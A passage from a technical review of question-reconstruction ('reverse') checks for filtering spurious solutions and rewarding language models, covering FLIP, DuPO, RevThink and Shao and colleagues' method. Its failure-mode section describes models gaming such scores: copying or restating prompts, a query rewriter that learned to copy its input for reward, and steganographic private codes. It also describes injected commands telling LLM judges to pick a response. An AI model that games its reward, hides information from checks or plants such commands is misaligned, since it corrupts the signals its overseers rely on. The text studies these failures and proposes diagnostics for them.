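| 2 | Its own right-answer solutions, all weighted equally, for one pass | 67.93 |
| 3 | The same, plus the reconstruction reward, for 1,000 steps | 36.28 |

Their own method reached 72.92. The most striking figure is 36.28, but the reward did not cause the first drop, because the reconstruction term in stage 2 trained only the reverse model, not the solver. Shao and colleagues attribute that drop to training equally on correct and spurious solutions.

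The collapse in stage 3 coincided with the reward, and it was much worse on questions whose answer is a single span of text than on those with numerical answers. On single-span questions, F1 was 10.01, compared with 79.79 for HardEM with a threshold, and fewer than 1 in 200 answers matched exactly. On numerical questions, F1 was 52.35, compared with 69.39.

The experiment shows that this reward failed despite some effort to stabilize it, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The solver was still training on spurious solutions in stage 3, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only harmful influence.

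The reward also has a flaw that better optimization wouldn't fix. Unlike the selection method, it isn't restricted to solutions with the right answer. Taken alone, the reward term is highest when the solver gives each possible solution a probability proportional to P(question | solution), whether or not its answer is right. If only the three apple solutions existed, 12 − 8 would get a probability of 0.50/0.75, or 67%. If there were also 100 equations with wrong answers and a reverse probability of 0.01 each, that would fall to 29%. Giving wrong answers zero reward and using the reverse score only for right ones would avoid this.

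So the comparison is good evidence that selection works better than Cheng and Lapata's method on DROP, but weak evidence about reconstruction rewards in general, especially with a fixed reverse model, a reward that treats wrong answers differently, or newer training algorithms.

### Dual learning

Training two models in opposite directions predates this method. In *dual learning*, which He and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2016, one model translates a sentence from, for example, English to German, and another translates it back. If the result is close to the original sentence, both translations were probably good. This gives a training signal for sentences without a human translation.

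Between 2017 and 2019, Tang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues applied similar ideas to pairs of tasks such as answering and generating questions. Shao and colleagues see three differences between dual learning and their own work. Dual learning needs some fully annotated examples so that both models start out reasonably good, whereas weak supervision provides none. In dual learning, the models also train on each other's sampled outputs, which may be invalid questions or solutions with wrong answers. Dual learning also usually uses each model's likelihood as a reward for the other, which leads to the instability described above.

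### FLIP as a reward for language models

A pretrained language model can reconstruct questions without any training on the task, which makes the need for annotated examples less pressing. Wang and colleagues used FLIP, their method of writing out the instruction and counting shared words, as a reward in GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, GRPO has the model write a group of responses and gives each one a reward. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. (GRPO comes from a 2024 paper whose first author, Zhihong Shao, also led the work on question reconstruction.)

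Wang and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B-Think-DPO, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already had preference training but not reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They took 12,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and sampled eight responses to each. A separate Qwen3 model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters reconstructed the prompt from each response. For comparison, they also trained the OLMo model using the same Qwen3 models as LLM judges that rated each response directly.

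| Training | BBH | GPQA | IFEval | IFBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 83.5 | 44.9 | 75.4 | 18.8 | 89.1 | 62.3 |
| 1.7B judge | 85.5 | 42.9 | 78.0 | 19.5 | 91.8 | 63.5 |
| 1.7B FLIP | 85.8 | 43.1 | 81.3 | 20.5 | 92.3 | 64.6 |
| 4B judge | 86.1 | 44.6 | 78.2 | 19.6 | 91.8 | 64.1 |
| 4B FLIP | 86.3 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 20.1 | 93.0 | 64.9 |
| Released model | 86.7 | 43.3 | 85.6 | 19.8 | 92.0 | 65.5 |

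(BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, GPQA has expert-written multiple-choice questions, IFEval and IFBench test precise instruction following, and Minerva Math has undergraduate-level problems. The released model is OLMo3-7B-Think, which also went through reinforcement learning on checkable answers.)

With the 4-billion-parameter model, FLIP raised the average by 2.6 points and the judge raised it by 1.8, so most of the improvement didn't depend on reconstruction. FLIP's lead was small, about 1 point, but it beat the judge of the same size on every benchmark. Its largest lead, 3.3 points, was on IFEval with the smaller model. That makes sense for a reward that compares instructions, though the lead was only 0.4 points with the larger model.

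Training also remained stable, unlike in the variational autoencoder experiment. Wang and colleagues never updated the Qwen3 model, so the reward function didn't change during training. Like selection, GRPO has the advantage of comparing only responses to the same prompt. If a prompt has unusual wording that no reconstruction would match, all eight responses get low scores and none is penalized for the wording.

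The comparison within a group can also amplify noise. Standard GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the spread of the group's scores. If a group had only two responses, with F1 scores of 0.341 and 0.318 like those in the atomic bomb example, the update would be the same as for scores of 1 and 0. A small accident of phrasing can therefore count as much as a completely off-topic response when it is the only difference within a group.

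This experiment shows that reconstruction can be a usable reward for general responses, at least with a small model as the grader. It doesn't test spurious solutions, because the prompts had no reference answers and the benchmarks mostly measure final answers or compliance with instructions.

### DuPO: recovering one hidden number

In *DuPO*, She, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that reconstructing the whole question doesn't work for mathematics. If the question is how many balls there are when 3 are red and 5 are blue, the answer is 8, but 8 could just as well be the answer to "What is 10 − 2?" They also note that a model may be good at solving problems but bad at writing them, so a reconstruction may fail even when the solution is correct. The ball example applies to bare answers, since a written solution usually contains much more of the question.

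To fix this, they hide one number in the question, as in FOBAR, and reward the model if it recovers that number from its own answer. The reward is binary, and they train with GRPO. The same model solves the problem and recovers the number, and training needs no reference answers.

Hiding an irrelevant number, such as the 4 returned apples, would give no useful reward. She and colleagues therefore sample many answers to each problem and keep a hidden-number question only if exactly one distinct answer leads back to the hidden number. Tuesday's 8 passes because only the answer 4 leads back to it. Without the filter, average accuracy was 3.6 points lower for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.4 points lower for one with 4 billion.

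The table shows the average accuracy of four models on competition problems from AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT, a tournament for high-school students.

| Model | Before | After DuPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 74.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 77.1 | 84.4 |

She and colleagues describe each score as an average over 32 attempts per problem. But the underlying scores of these four models all correspond to whole numbers of problems solved, which would be very unlikely with 32 attempts. If they come from single attempts, many of the gains on individual tests amount to only one or two problems. Still, scores rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test and stayed the same in the other, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to luck.

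The most informative experiment compares DuPO with ordinary outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning on the same problems. Qwen3-4B-Base improved at nearly the same rate under both methods, reaching an average accuracy of about 35% after 600 steps. Scoring solutions by whether a hidden number could be recovered from them was therefore about as useful for training as scoring them against the correct answer.

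This is useful when nobody has the answers. But DuPO, like the earlier methods that hide a number, uses only the final answer. It can therefore replace the answer labels in weak supervision, but it can't correct for spurious solutions that match those labels.

### Training on backward questions

Some work uses the reverse direction to create training data, without computing a reverse score. *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RevThink, in which a large teacher model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes examples for a smaller student. For each question, the teacher writes forward reasoning, a backward question that swaps the answer with one of the given facts, and reasoning that answers the backward question.

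For the apple problem, the backward question could be: "A shop sold 12 apples on Monday, which was 4 more than on Tuesday. How many did it sell on Tuesday?" The student learns to produce the forward reasoning and the backward question from the original question, and the backward reasoning from the backward question. At test time the student reasons only forward, which takes no extra computation.

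RevThink raised the average accuracy of the student Mistral-7B from 50.6% to 63.2% across eight datasets of commonsense, mathematical and logical reasoning. Training on the teacher's forward reasoning alone gave 56.1%, and adding another forward solution for each question gave 57.5%. The 57.5% result is the fairer baseline, because RevThink also gives the student more text to learn from.

On Date Understanding, a set of questions about calendar dates, the student reached 48.5% accuracy when trained on forward reasoning alone. Adding the backward question raised this to 62.8%, and adding the backward reasoning as well raised it to 70.4%. But when the student learned only to answer backward questions, its accuracy on StrategyQA was 52.4%, slightly below the 53.9% it had without training. Chen and colleagues suggest that backward questions differ too much from the questions in the test.

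RevThink also filters its data for consistency, keeping an example only if the forward reasoning reaches the correct answer and the teacher judges that the backward reasoning agrees with the original question. The consistency prompt contains the original question, its correct answer, the backward question and the backward reasoning, but not the forward reasoning, so the filter isn't a reverse check on the forward reasoning. If the teacher wrote "4 apples came back, so the answer is 4", the answer would be correct, and the backward question above would still lead to 8, which agrees with the original. This spurious reasoning would pass both filters, though a strong teacher may rarely write it.

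In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that RevThink's filter may remove hard examples that would help the student generalize. In their method, DeepSeek-R1 writes three kinds of backward question. One swaps the answer with a given fact, another asks what must be true for an intermediate result to hold, and the last presents a solution containing an error to diagnose. DeepSeek-R1 also writes the backward reasoning and checks it, so this method also has a filter. The student trains on easy examples, then on hard ones, and finally with reinforcement learning.

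The reward in that last stage has two parts, neither of which uses question reconstruction. The first rewards the model for starting in the mode, forward or backward reasoning, that a small classifier predicts will suit the problem. The second depends on whether the answer is correct and how long the response is. For a correct answer of length L, it is cos(πL / 2L_max), where L_max is the maximum length. This falls from 1 for a very short response to 0 for one of maximum length, so like any bonus for brevity it slightly favors copying the 4.

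The four tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and a set of 300 backward problems that Liu and colleagues wrote. The average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rose from 64.6% to 68.2% after both rounds of fine-tuning and to 71.0% after reinforcement learning. Average response length fell by about a quarter. Qwen3-14B gained only about 1 point, reaching 87.9%. (The paper gives the model's starting average as 87.4%, but the four scores average 86.8%.) These results suggest that practice with backward problems helps small models, but they don't show whether the models' forward reasoning became more valid.

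### Frozen, shared and jointly trained reverse models

Two other methods from 2025 train on reconstruction directly. *Cycle-Instruct* (2025) turns raw text into examples for teaching a language model to follow instructions. It trains two models together, one that answers questions and one that writes questions from answers. Its objective penalizes cases where the original question can't be recovered from the generated answer. This is close to dual learning, but it starts without human-written question-answer pairs.

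*SUDER* (2025) applies the idea to a model that both describes images and generates them. The model scores its own output by how well the output accounts for the input, for instance by how probable a description makes the original image. The paper either trains the model on pairs of outputs, so that it learns to prefer the highest-scoring sample to the lowest-scoring one, or uses the scores as rewards in GRPO. Training on pairs is similar to Shao and colleagues' selection method, except that the model also learns what to avoid.

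| Method | Reverse model | What it recovers | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | trained alongside the solver | the question | selects a right-answer solution |
| Variational autoencoder | trained alongside the solver | the question | reward |
| Cycle-Instruct | trained alongside the solver | the question | reconstruction penalty |
| FLIP | frozen | the instruction | reward |
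| DuPO | same model as the solver | one hidden number | reward |
| SUDER | same model as the solver | the input text or image | preference pairs or reward |

A jointly trained reverse model can learn the conventions of a task, which matters for equations and database queries. But its scores change as it learns, so it is better suited to choosing among solutions than to providing a reward. A frozen model gives a steady reward, but its mistakes remain throughout training. Using one model for both solving and reconstruction saves memory, and reconstruction can improve along with solving, but the solver then has some influence over its own score.

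Only the first method in the table combines full reconstruction with a requirement that the answer be correct, a combination that targets spurious solutions. It hasn't become common even for database queries, one of the tasks where Shao and colleagues tested it. *Reward Blindness* (2026) identifies three kinds of reward that dominate reinforcement learning for this task, and question reconstruction isn't among them. One checks whether the query returns the right result, another adds partial credit for things like valid syntax and choosing the right columns, and the third compares the query's structure with that of a correct query. Comparing structures can catch a spurious query, but it requires correct queries, which weak supervision doesn't provide. The developers of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, a system that checks only the result, left out additional rewards because they worried about unstable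 training.

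## How the check fails and how to notice

A reverse check can fail by giving a high score to a bad solution or a low score to a good one. Some failures follow from what the score measures, so a better reverse model wouldn't remove them. Others come from a weak reverse model, the way training uses it, or the candidates it chooses among.

### Errors that leave the question recoverable

Xue and colleagues used their reconstruction method, RCoT, to correct ChatGPT's answers to math word problems. They sorted 100 of its wrong answers by cause and counted how often RCoT had found the cause.

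| Cause of the wrong answer | Example | Found by RCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | the problem gives tomorrow's date, but the solution treats it as today's | 5 of 6 |
| Invented condition | boxes that weigh 15 pounds become 16-pound boxes | 16 of 31 |
| Misread question | the solution gives the time to reach the end of a cave, not the distance | 5 of 8 |
| Other, such as arithmetic or logic | 12 − 8 = 5 | 0 of 55 |

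(The last example comes from the apple problem.) RCoT found 26 of the 45 misreadings and none of the other errors. This is expected because a solution with 12 − 8 = 5 leads back to the same question as one with 12 − 8 = 4. Newer models make fewer arithmetic mistakes than ChatGPT did in 2023, but the check would still miss any they do make.

RCoT found only about half of the invented conditions. The box example suggests one reason. The solution assumes 15 pounds for the contents and 1 pound for the box, so it contains both the correct number and the wrong one, and a reconstruction could use either.

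Some factual errors do change the reconstructed question. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a response names the panda as the animal that symbolizes the United States, and a model may infer from it a question about China. Catching factual errors this way can't be very reliable, though, since their method, FLIP, which writes out the inferred instruction and counts the words it shares with the original, did only slightly better than chance on factual accuracy.

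Weakly supervised training already excludes solutions with wrong answers, but a written solution can contain two errors that cancel out, such as "12 − 8 = 5, and rounding down gives 4". Such a solution passes both checks because its answer is right and the original question can be reconstructed from it.

The check is failing if wrong answers score about as well as right ones on problems with known answers. A program that recomputes every calculation will catch the arithmetic errors with little computation, but errors of logic need a separate check of the steps.

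### Solutions that restate the question

A solution that repeats the question before giving an invalid derivation can also score well, because the reverse model only has to copy the question. Wang and colleagues offer three replies to this concern about FLIP.

- Few responses repeat the instruction, and simple rules can detect or discourage the ones that do.
- Responses that begin by repeating the instruction are often good ones.
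- The reconstruction still depends on the rest of the response, because the model doesn't simply copy the repeated text.

Their own counts weaken the first reply. Before any training with FLIP, their OLMo model copied part of the prompt in 29.3% of its responses to IFBench, copied the whole prompt in another 5.3%, and paraphrased it in 34.3%. The second reply may be true of ordinary responses but could stop being true once a model earns a reward for repeating the instruction.

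To test how easily added text misleads FLIP, Wang and colleagues inserted sentences into rejected responses from RewardBench2. Some were commands aimed at LLM judges, such as an order to always choose this response. Another was a paraphrase of the instruction, written by GPT-5-mini. FLIP remained more accurate than the judges, but it started well ahead and could have lost more accuracy than they did. Wang and colleagues also note that developers may train models to resist commands aimed at judges, but nobody has trained them to resist attacks on FLIP.

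A test like this is weak evidence about a model trained against the score, because it tries one paraphrase per response, while training tries many variations and reinforces whatever raises the reward. *SAGE* (2025) describes a related task in which a model rewrites search queries and is rewarded for good search results. Modern search systems do well with the original query, so the model soon learned to copy it.

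The better test is to train a model with the score and count how often it repeats the prompt, which Wang and colleagues also did. After 400 training steps, in which FLIP scored about 77,000 responses, full copying fell from 5.3% to 2.3% and partial copying from 29.3% to 20.3%. Paraphrasing was nearly unchanged at 35.3%. This is the strongest evidence on the question, and it shows that training with FLIP doesn't have to produce copying, but it comes from a single model, and longer training could have a different result. A response can also make the prompt easier to reconstruct without repeating it, for instance by including all of the prompt's nouns.

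Skipping the reconstruction and choosing the response that shared the most words with the instruction rewarded copying. On IFEval, this method's accuracy rose from 54.0% with one candidate response to 58.7% with two, then fell to 52.3% with 16. FLIP's accuracy rose to 62.5% with 16. If the score keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls, the model or the selection is probably exploiting the score.

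*SAGE* subtracts a fixed penalty when the new query is identical to the original, but a model could avoid the penalty by changing one word. Deleting the restated text before scoring is a stronger remedy. In the apple example, this leaves "4 came back, so the answer is 4", and the question reconstructed from that is about returns.

### Short answers and solutions that fit many questions

The answer "4" fits countless questions, so failing to reconstruct the original question from it doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues excluded two parts of RewardBench2 for similar reasons. One part has only one-word answers. In the other, the correct response is to refuse an unsafe request, and "I can't help with that" fits any such request.

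One proposal for refusals is to reverse the score, so that a response is penalized if it leads back to the unsafe request. But a developer would first have to know which requests are unsafe. The reversed score could also penalize a good refusal that explains itself, because the request is easy to reconstruct from "I can't explain how to make this poison".

Wang and colleagues say they found no case in their data where several different instructions fit the same response. That is plausible for long responses to detailed requests, but it doesn't hold for short formal solutions. For example, 12 − 8 is the solution to both "how many more on Monday?" and "how many fewer on Tuesday?"

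Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, gave 16 language models an answer and had them write a question with that answer. When the answer was a bare number, no model's question matched the original, even when the question was valid. With a noun added for context, up to 40% of GPT-4's valid questions matched. Given "120 counties", for example, GPT-4 asked about Kentucky, as the original question had.

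If several reconstructions generated from the same solution all differ, the solution doesn't contain enough information for the check. The remedy is to score the full derivation along with the accompanying text, and to compare scores only among solutions to the same question. For one-word answers, comparing them with a known answer is simpler and more reliable.

### A weak reverse model

A reconstruction can also fail because the reverse model is bad at writing questions. In the same study, the models were much worse at writing questions for numerical answers than at answering such questions. For whole numbers between 100 and 999, the gap was more than 80 percentage points for Command-R and Llama 3. With text answers, such as the name of a painter, the models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them.

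Many of the failed questions were too complicated. Given the answer 855, Claude 3 Opus asked for the sum of the first 18 positive odd integers, which is 324. The models often answered their own invalid questions correctly (33% of the time for Opus), so they weren't simply unable to do the calculation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy at writing questions by about 15 points, but it was still much less accurate at writing them than at answering them.

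Some models also generated the same question for different answers. Llama 3 70B produced 379 duplicate questions for the 900 numbers. If a reverse model generates the same question regardless of the solution, the check can't separate good solutions from bad ones, even if each question looks reasonable.

These results probably overstate the problem for a normal reverse check, where the model has the derivation and often the text too. Writing a question for "12 − 8 = 4" and the shop's figures is much easier than writing one for the number 4. But the results still show that the reverse model can cause a low score.

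A weak reverse model can harm a solver's training while barely changing its answer accuracy, so a developer who looks only at answers may not notice. On the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the largest solution sets, Shao and colleagues tried a small reverse model that had not been pretrained. The solver's test solution accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 45.6% when they used BART as the reverse model. Its answer accuracy was 67.5%, against 68.4% with BART.

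The most direct safeguard is to check a few hundred solutions by hand and measure how often the reverse model ranks a correct one above a spurious one. One can also test a single reconstructed question by having a model answer it and comparing that answer with the solution's. If the reverse model turns 12 − 8 = 4 into "how many apples did the shop sell in total?", the answer is 20 rather than 4 because the reconstruction is wrong. But a correct reconstruction of 12 − 8 = 5 also produces a mismatch, since its answer is 4. A mismatch therefore shows that there is an error, but not whether it is in the solution or the reconstruction.

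### Private codes and shared misreadings

When the solver and the reverse model train together, they could in theory learn a private code, in which solutions identify their questions without answering them. The earlier solver that swapped 12 − 8 and 8 − 4 is an example.

The clearest measurements of such codes come from other tasks. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. After both had learned to translate, they were trained further on image captions. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, and the second learned to predict that sentence from the first model's English. This resembles a reverse score, except that the target is a German translation instead of the original French.

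| Training on the captions | BLEU of the English | BLEU of the German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 to 25.05 | 26.88 to 27.67 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the image | 23.65 to 26.24 | 27.82 to 28.08 |

When both models trained freely, the German improved by 8 points, but the English lost more than half of its score. Training only the second model gave 6 of those 8 points without any drift.

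A reward for fluency helped, but fluent English can still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a code in which "democracy is a political system" means "2 elephants and 1 lion". The reward for matching the image ties the English to something outside the two models. In weak supervision, the correct answer partly does this, but it can't distinguish between solutions that all give 4.

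Another measured case is CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another and back, with a penalty if the original doesn't reappear. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) shows that CycleGAN learned to hide information about the original in a nearly invisible pattern in the translated image. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) removes this pattern with a filter between the two translation steps. On microscope images of cell nuclei, this improved the results of models that used the generated images. For written reasoning, another model could similarly paraphrase the solution before the reverse model reads it, which should destroy codes that depend on exact wording.

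These experiments show that joint training can produce private codes, but not that it did so in Shao and colleagues' method. Their solver has much less room to develop a code than one that writes free-form reasoning, because it trains only on a fixed set of solutions that all give the correct answer.

Training on varied problems makes a code harder to maintain. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied pairs of models where one writes instructions and the other carries them out. They proved that training on several tasks removes drift in a simple family of signaling games, and found that it reduced drift in a complex strategy game. This fits the earlier example of the second shop, where computing 8 − 4 for "how many more" stops working once the numbers change.

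Limiting what the reward can change also helps. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) trained a model to describe an image so that a listener could pick it out from a pair. In the most successful approach, a fixed captioning model wrote 20 descriptions and the reward affected only the choice among them. People understood these descriptions better than those from the other methods. Shao and colleagues similarly restrict the solver to ordinary equations and queries by selecting from a fixed set of solutions.

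Lazaridou and colleagues also evaluated every speaker with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. The same idea works for a reverse check. If the score from the jointly trained reverse model rises while the score from one trained separately stays flat or falls, the solver and the reverse model trained with it have probably developed a code.

A shared misreading is harder to detect because it needs no joint training. If one language model both solves the question and reconstructs it, it may misunderstand a phrase in the same way both times, so the two errors cancel. ChatGPT did both jobs in RCoT, which may explain some of the 19 misreadings the method missed, though others probably came from faulty comparisons. A second reverse model helps only if it doesn't share the misreading, so it should come from a different model family or learn from solutions that people have checked.

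### Solutions written backwards from the answer

Developers often create training data by giving a language model a question and its answer, then having it write the reasoning. The model may then justify the answer instead of deriving it. For example, it might write "the difference between Monday's and Tuesday's sales must be 4, which fits the figures". A reverse model can easily recover the question from this, even though the reasoning doesn't include the subtraction.

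Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how strongly such reasoning depends on the answer. One measure is the overlap between the reasoning and the answer, counting only content words that aren't in the question. Another is how much easier the answer is to predict with the reasoning than without it. The third looks at the writing process and averages, over all tokens of the reasoning, the difference

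H(next token | question, reasoning so far) − H(next token | question, answer, reasoning so far).

H is entropy, so this is how much seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about what comes next. The table gives all three on a common scale, where higher scores mean more dependence.

| Instructions to the model | Word overlap | Effect on each token | Predictability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that leads to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
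| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, in stronger terms | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| First plan the steps without any values | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap but increased the answer's effect on each token. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Planning the steps first, with labels such as "infer" and "evaluate", lowered all three scores.

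It is less clear how much training on such reasoning harms a model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on reasoning written with the answer in view, and to 44.2% with a refined version of the planning method. But the training questions came from general chat and contained little competition mathematics, which could explain much of the drop. In a smaller comparison on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, training on reasoning written without the answer gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for reasoning written with it. This suggests a modest loss in performance on tasks similar to the training data.

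The token measure is the most useful warning sign, because valid reasoning also makes the answer predictable. The simplest remedy is to have the model reason without seeing the answer, then discard solutions that reach a wrong one. This stops the model from writing towards a known result, but it doesn't remove lucky guesses.

### Missing and unusual solutions

The reverse model can choose only among the candidates it receives. Shao and colleagues report that their solution sets cover 93.2% of the training examples in DROP and 98.8% in WikiSQL. Even when a question has a solution set, the set may not contain the correct solution. In one DROP example, the solver has to compare four of a kicker's field goals, but the search allowed at most two numbers in solutions of this type. The solver trained with the reverse model and the one trained with the threshold version of HardEM both used only two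 of the four. Shao and colleagues suspect that the limited solution sets caused this.

Selecting the highest score makes the problem worse, because some solution always comes first. If the search for the apple question had allowed only single numbers, copying the 4 would have been the only candidate, and the solver would have trained on it however low its score. An unusually low best score for a question is a warning sign. One could skip such questions by setting a threshold on the log-probability per token. One could also search again with more complex solutions allowed, though a wider search also finds more spurious ones.

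A threshold can reject valid solutions that score low because they are unusual. (12 + 8) − 2 × 8 = 4 is a correct way to find the difference between the two days' sales, but a reverse model trained mostly on simple subtractions may give it a low score. Trying the same formula on other numbers can show whether it is valid. For the shop that sells 15 apples and then 9, with 2 returned, it gives (15 + 9) − 2 × 9 = 6, which is correct, while copying the number of returns gives 2. This test works for equations and database queries, but for written reasoning, someone has to read a sample of low-scoring solutions that reached the right answer.

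### Diagnostic tests

Four tests cover most of these failures. The test that swaps questions needs some care, because common questions get higher probabilities after any solution. One way around this is to take two questions about the same text, q₁ and q₂, with correct solutions z₁ and z₂, and compute

[log P(q₁ | z₁) + log P(q₂ | z₂)] − [log P(q₁ | z₂) + log P(q₂ | z₁)].

Each question appears once in each bracket, so its general popularity cancels out. The result should be clearly positive. The two questions should be similar, since almost any reverse model can tell a question about apples from one about field goals.

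| Test | What to do | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete restated text | remove sentences that repeat or paraphrase the question, then score the solution again | the solution loses its lead over other candidates | the score rewards repetition |
| Swap questions | score two solutions with their own questions and with each other's | the difference above is close to zero or negative | a weak reverse model, or solutions that fit many questions |
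| Insert an arithmetic error | change 12 − 8 = 4 to 12 − 8 = 5 | the score barely changes | the check can't detect wrong calculations, so they need a separate check |
| Hold out a second reverse model | score the solver's outputs with a separate model that plays no part in its training | the first model's scores rise but the second's don't | a private code or another way of exploiting the first model |

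## Whether the check reduces learning from spurious solutions

A solver that copies the number of returned apples gets the apple question right, so higher answer accuracy doesn't prove that a solver has stopped learning from spurious solutions. Higher accuracy is still indirect evidence, because a spurious method usually gives wrong answers once the numbers change. Direct evidence requires measuring solution accuracy, the share of solutions that are themselves correct. It also requires a comparison in which only the check differs, with the same solver, training data and amount of training.

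Shao and colleagues come close to testing this. On each dataset, they train the same solver on the same solution sets, with and without a reverse model to choose among the solutions. But only WikiSQL comes with human-written solutions, so on the other three datasets automatic scoring assesses only the answers.

### Answers on four datasets

The table compares the check with HardEM, which relies on the solver's own confidence, and with HardEM's threshold variant. The scores are exact match for Quasar-T and WebQuestions, F1 for DROP and answer accuracy for WikiSQL, all in percent.

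| Dataset | HardEM | HardEM with threshold | Reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar-T | 40.7 | 41.9 | 44.0 |
| WebQuestions | 18.0 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| DROP | 71.88 | 72.35 | 72.92 |
| WikiSQL | 84.1 | 84.1 | 85.6 |

All four gains are statistically significant, but they are small. On DROP, the difference in exact matches (69.35% against 69.06%) is not significant.

On DROP, though, nearly all of the gain came from questions with numerical answers, where the check should help because several equations can produce the same answer by coincidence. These questions make up 62% of the test set, and their F1 rose from 69.39 to 70.27. On questions whose answer is a single span of text, the check did slightly worse than HardEM with a threshold. The check's lead was also largest on test questions with many candidate solutions.

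On WikiSQL, the same solver reaches 86.2% when it trains on the human-written queries. The check therefore closes 1.5 points of a 2.1-point gap without using any of those queries.

### Solutions when most candidates are spurious

As a harder test, Shao and colleagues trained only on the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the largest solution sets. These questions have 1,554.6 candidates on average, about five times the average in the full training data. HardEM's solution accuracy on the ordinary test set fell below 14%, with or without the threshold. With the check, accuracy was 45.6%.

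This is the strongest result in favor of the method, but the two training schedules differ. With the check, HardEM starts only after nine of the 20 passes, so some of the gain could come from the delay. A useful control would be to train on a randomly chosen member of each solution set for the first nine passes. Shao and colleagues didn't run it, but their comparison of reverse models provides some of the missing evidence.

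| Reverse model | Solution accuracy (%) | Answer accuracy (%) | Solution accuracy as a share of answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no pretraining | 24.9 | 67.5 | 37 |
| Small, pretrained on the training questions | 48.5 | 68.4 | 71 |
| BART | 45.6 | 68.4 | 67 |

The two small models have the same number of layers. The only difference Shao and colleagues describe is that one was first trained for a single pass to reproduce the training questions, half the time from versions with missing words. This extra training raised the solver's solution accuracy by 23.6 points, but its answer accuracy by only 0.9. A delay in HardEM can't explain this difference, so the quality of the reverse model must matter.

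It's surprising that pretraining the reverse model to restore questions helps so much, because this teaches it nothing about which solution goes with which question. Pretraining may help by teaching the model to copy. A reverse model that copies well can quickly learn to favor WikiSQL queries with the right conditions, since these contain words from the question. Solutions on DROP contain fewer words from the question, and pretraining barely mattered there. F1 was 72.4 without it, 72.7 with the small pretrained model and 72.9 with BART.

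The solution accuracies are probably too low in absolute terms, because a query counts as correct only if it is identical to the human-written one, and some different queries are also valid. Even so, the check clearly doesn't remove the problem. With BART, about a third of the correct answers still come from queries that don't match. The experiment selects the questions where HardEM should struggle most, so the gain on a typical dataset is probably smaller.

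### Picking the right query

Shao and colleagues also tested whether a solver can recognize a correct query. For each question in the WikiSQL development set, they gave it up to ten queries that all produce the right answer, including the human-written one. The solver picked the query it assigned the highest probability. The table shows how often it picked the human-written query after training on the same 10,000 questions.

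| Passes through the data | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardEM | 61.3 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Reverse check | 79.7 | 82.8 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 87.4 |

The gap was 18 to 21 points during the passes in which the reverse model chose the solutions, and nearly 26 points after all ten passes, one of which used HardEM. The jump at the end fits the idea that HardEM works well once the correct solution is already ranked first.

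To test whether the benefit comes simply from BART's pretraining, Shao and colleagues used BART as the solver and trained it with HardEM. It did about as well as the usual solver trained with HardEM and much worse than the usual solver trained with the check. BART's knowledge of language therefore isn't enough to avoid spurious queries when BART only goes from question to query.

Picking a query is much easier than writing one. Half of the training questions have at most four candidates, and if the development questions are similar, even random guessing would often succeed. When a question has a thousand candidates, a random sample of nine spurious ones will usually leave out the one most easily mistaken for the correct query. This probably helps explain why scores here are so much higher than the 45.6% for written queries.

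### Inspecting solutions by hand

DROP has no human-written solutions, so Shao and colleagues inspected some of their solver's solutions themselves. In a random sample of 50 test questions that the solver answered correctly, 46 of the solutions (92%) were also correct. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. This result shows that the solver usually reasons correctly on DROP, but without a matching figure for HardEM, it doesn't show that the check is responsible.

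A second sample does compare methods. It consists of 50 questions that all three solvers answered correctly but with different solutions.

| Training method | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| HardEM | 10% |
| HardEM with threshold | 30% |
| Reverse check | 58% |

In one question from the case studies, the solver has to combine the year missionaries arrived in Ayutthaya with the year a seminary opened. The solver trained with the check used both years, while the one trained with the threshold missed the year the missionaries arrived.

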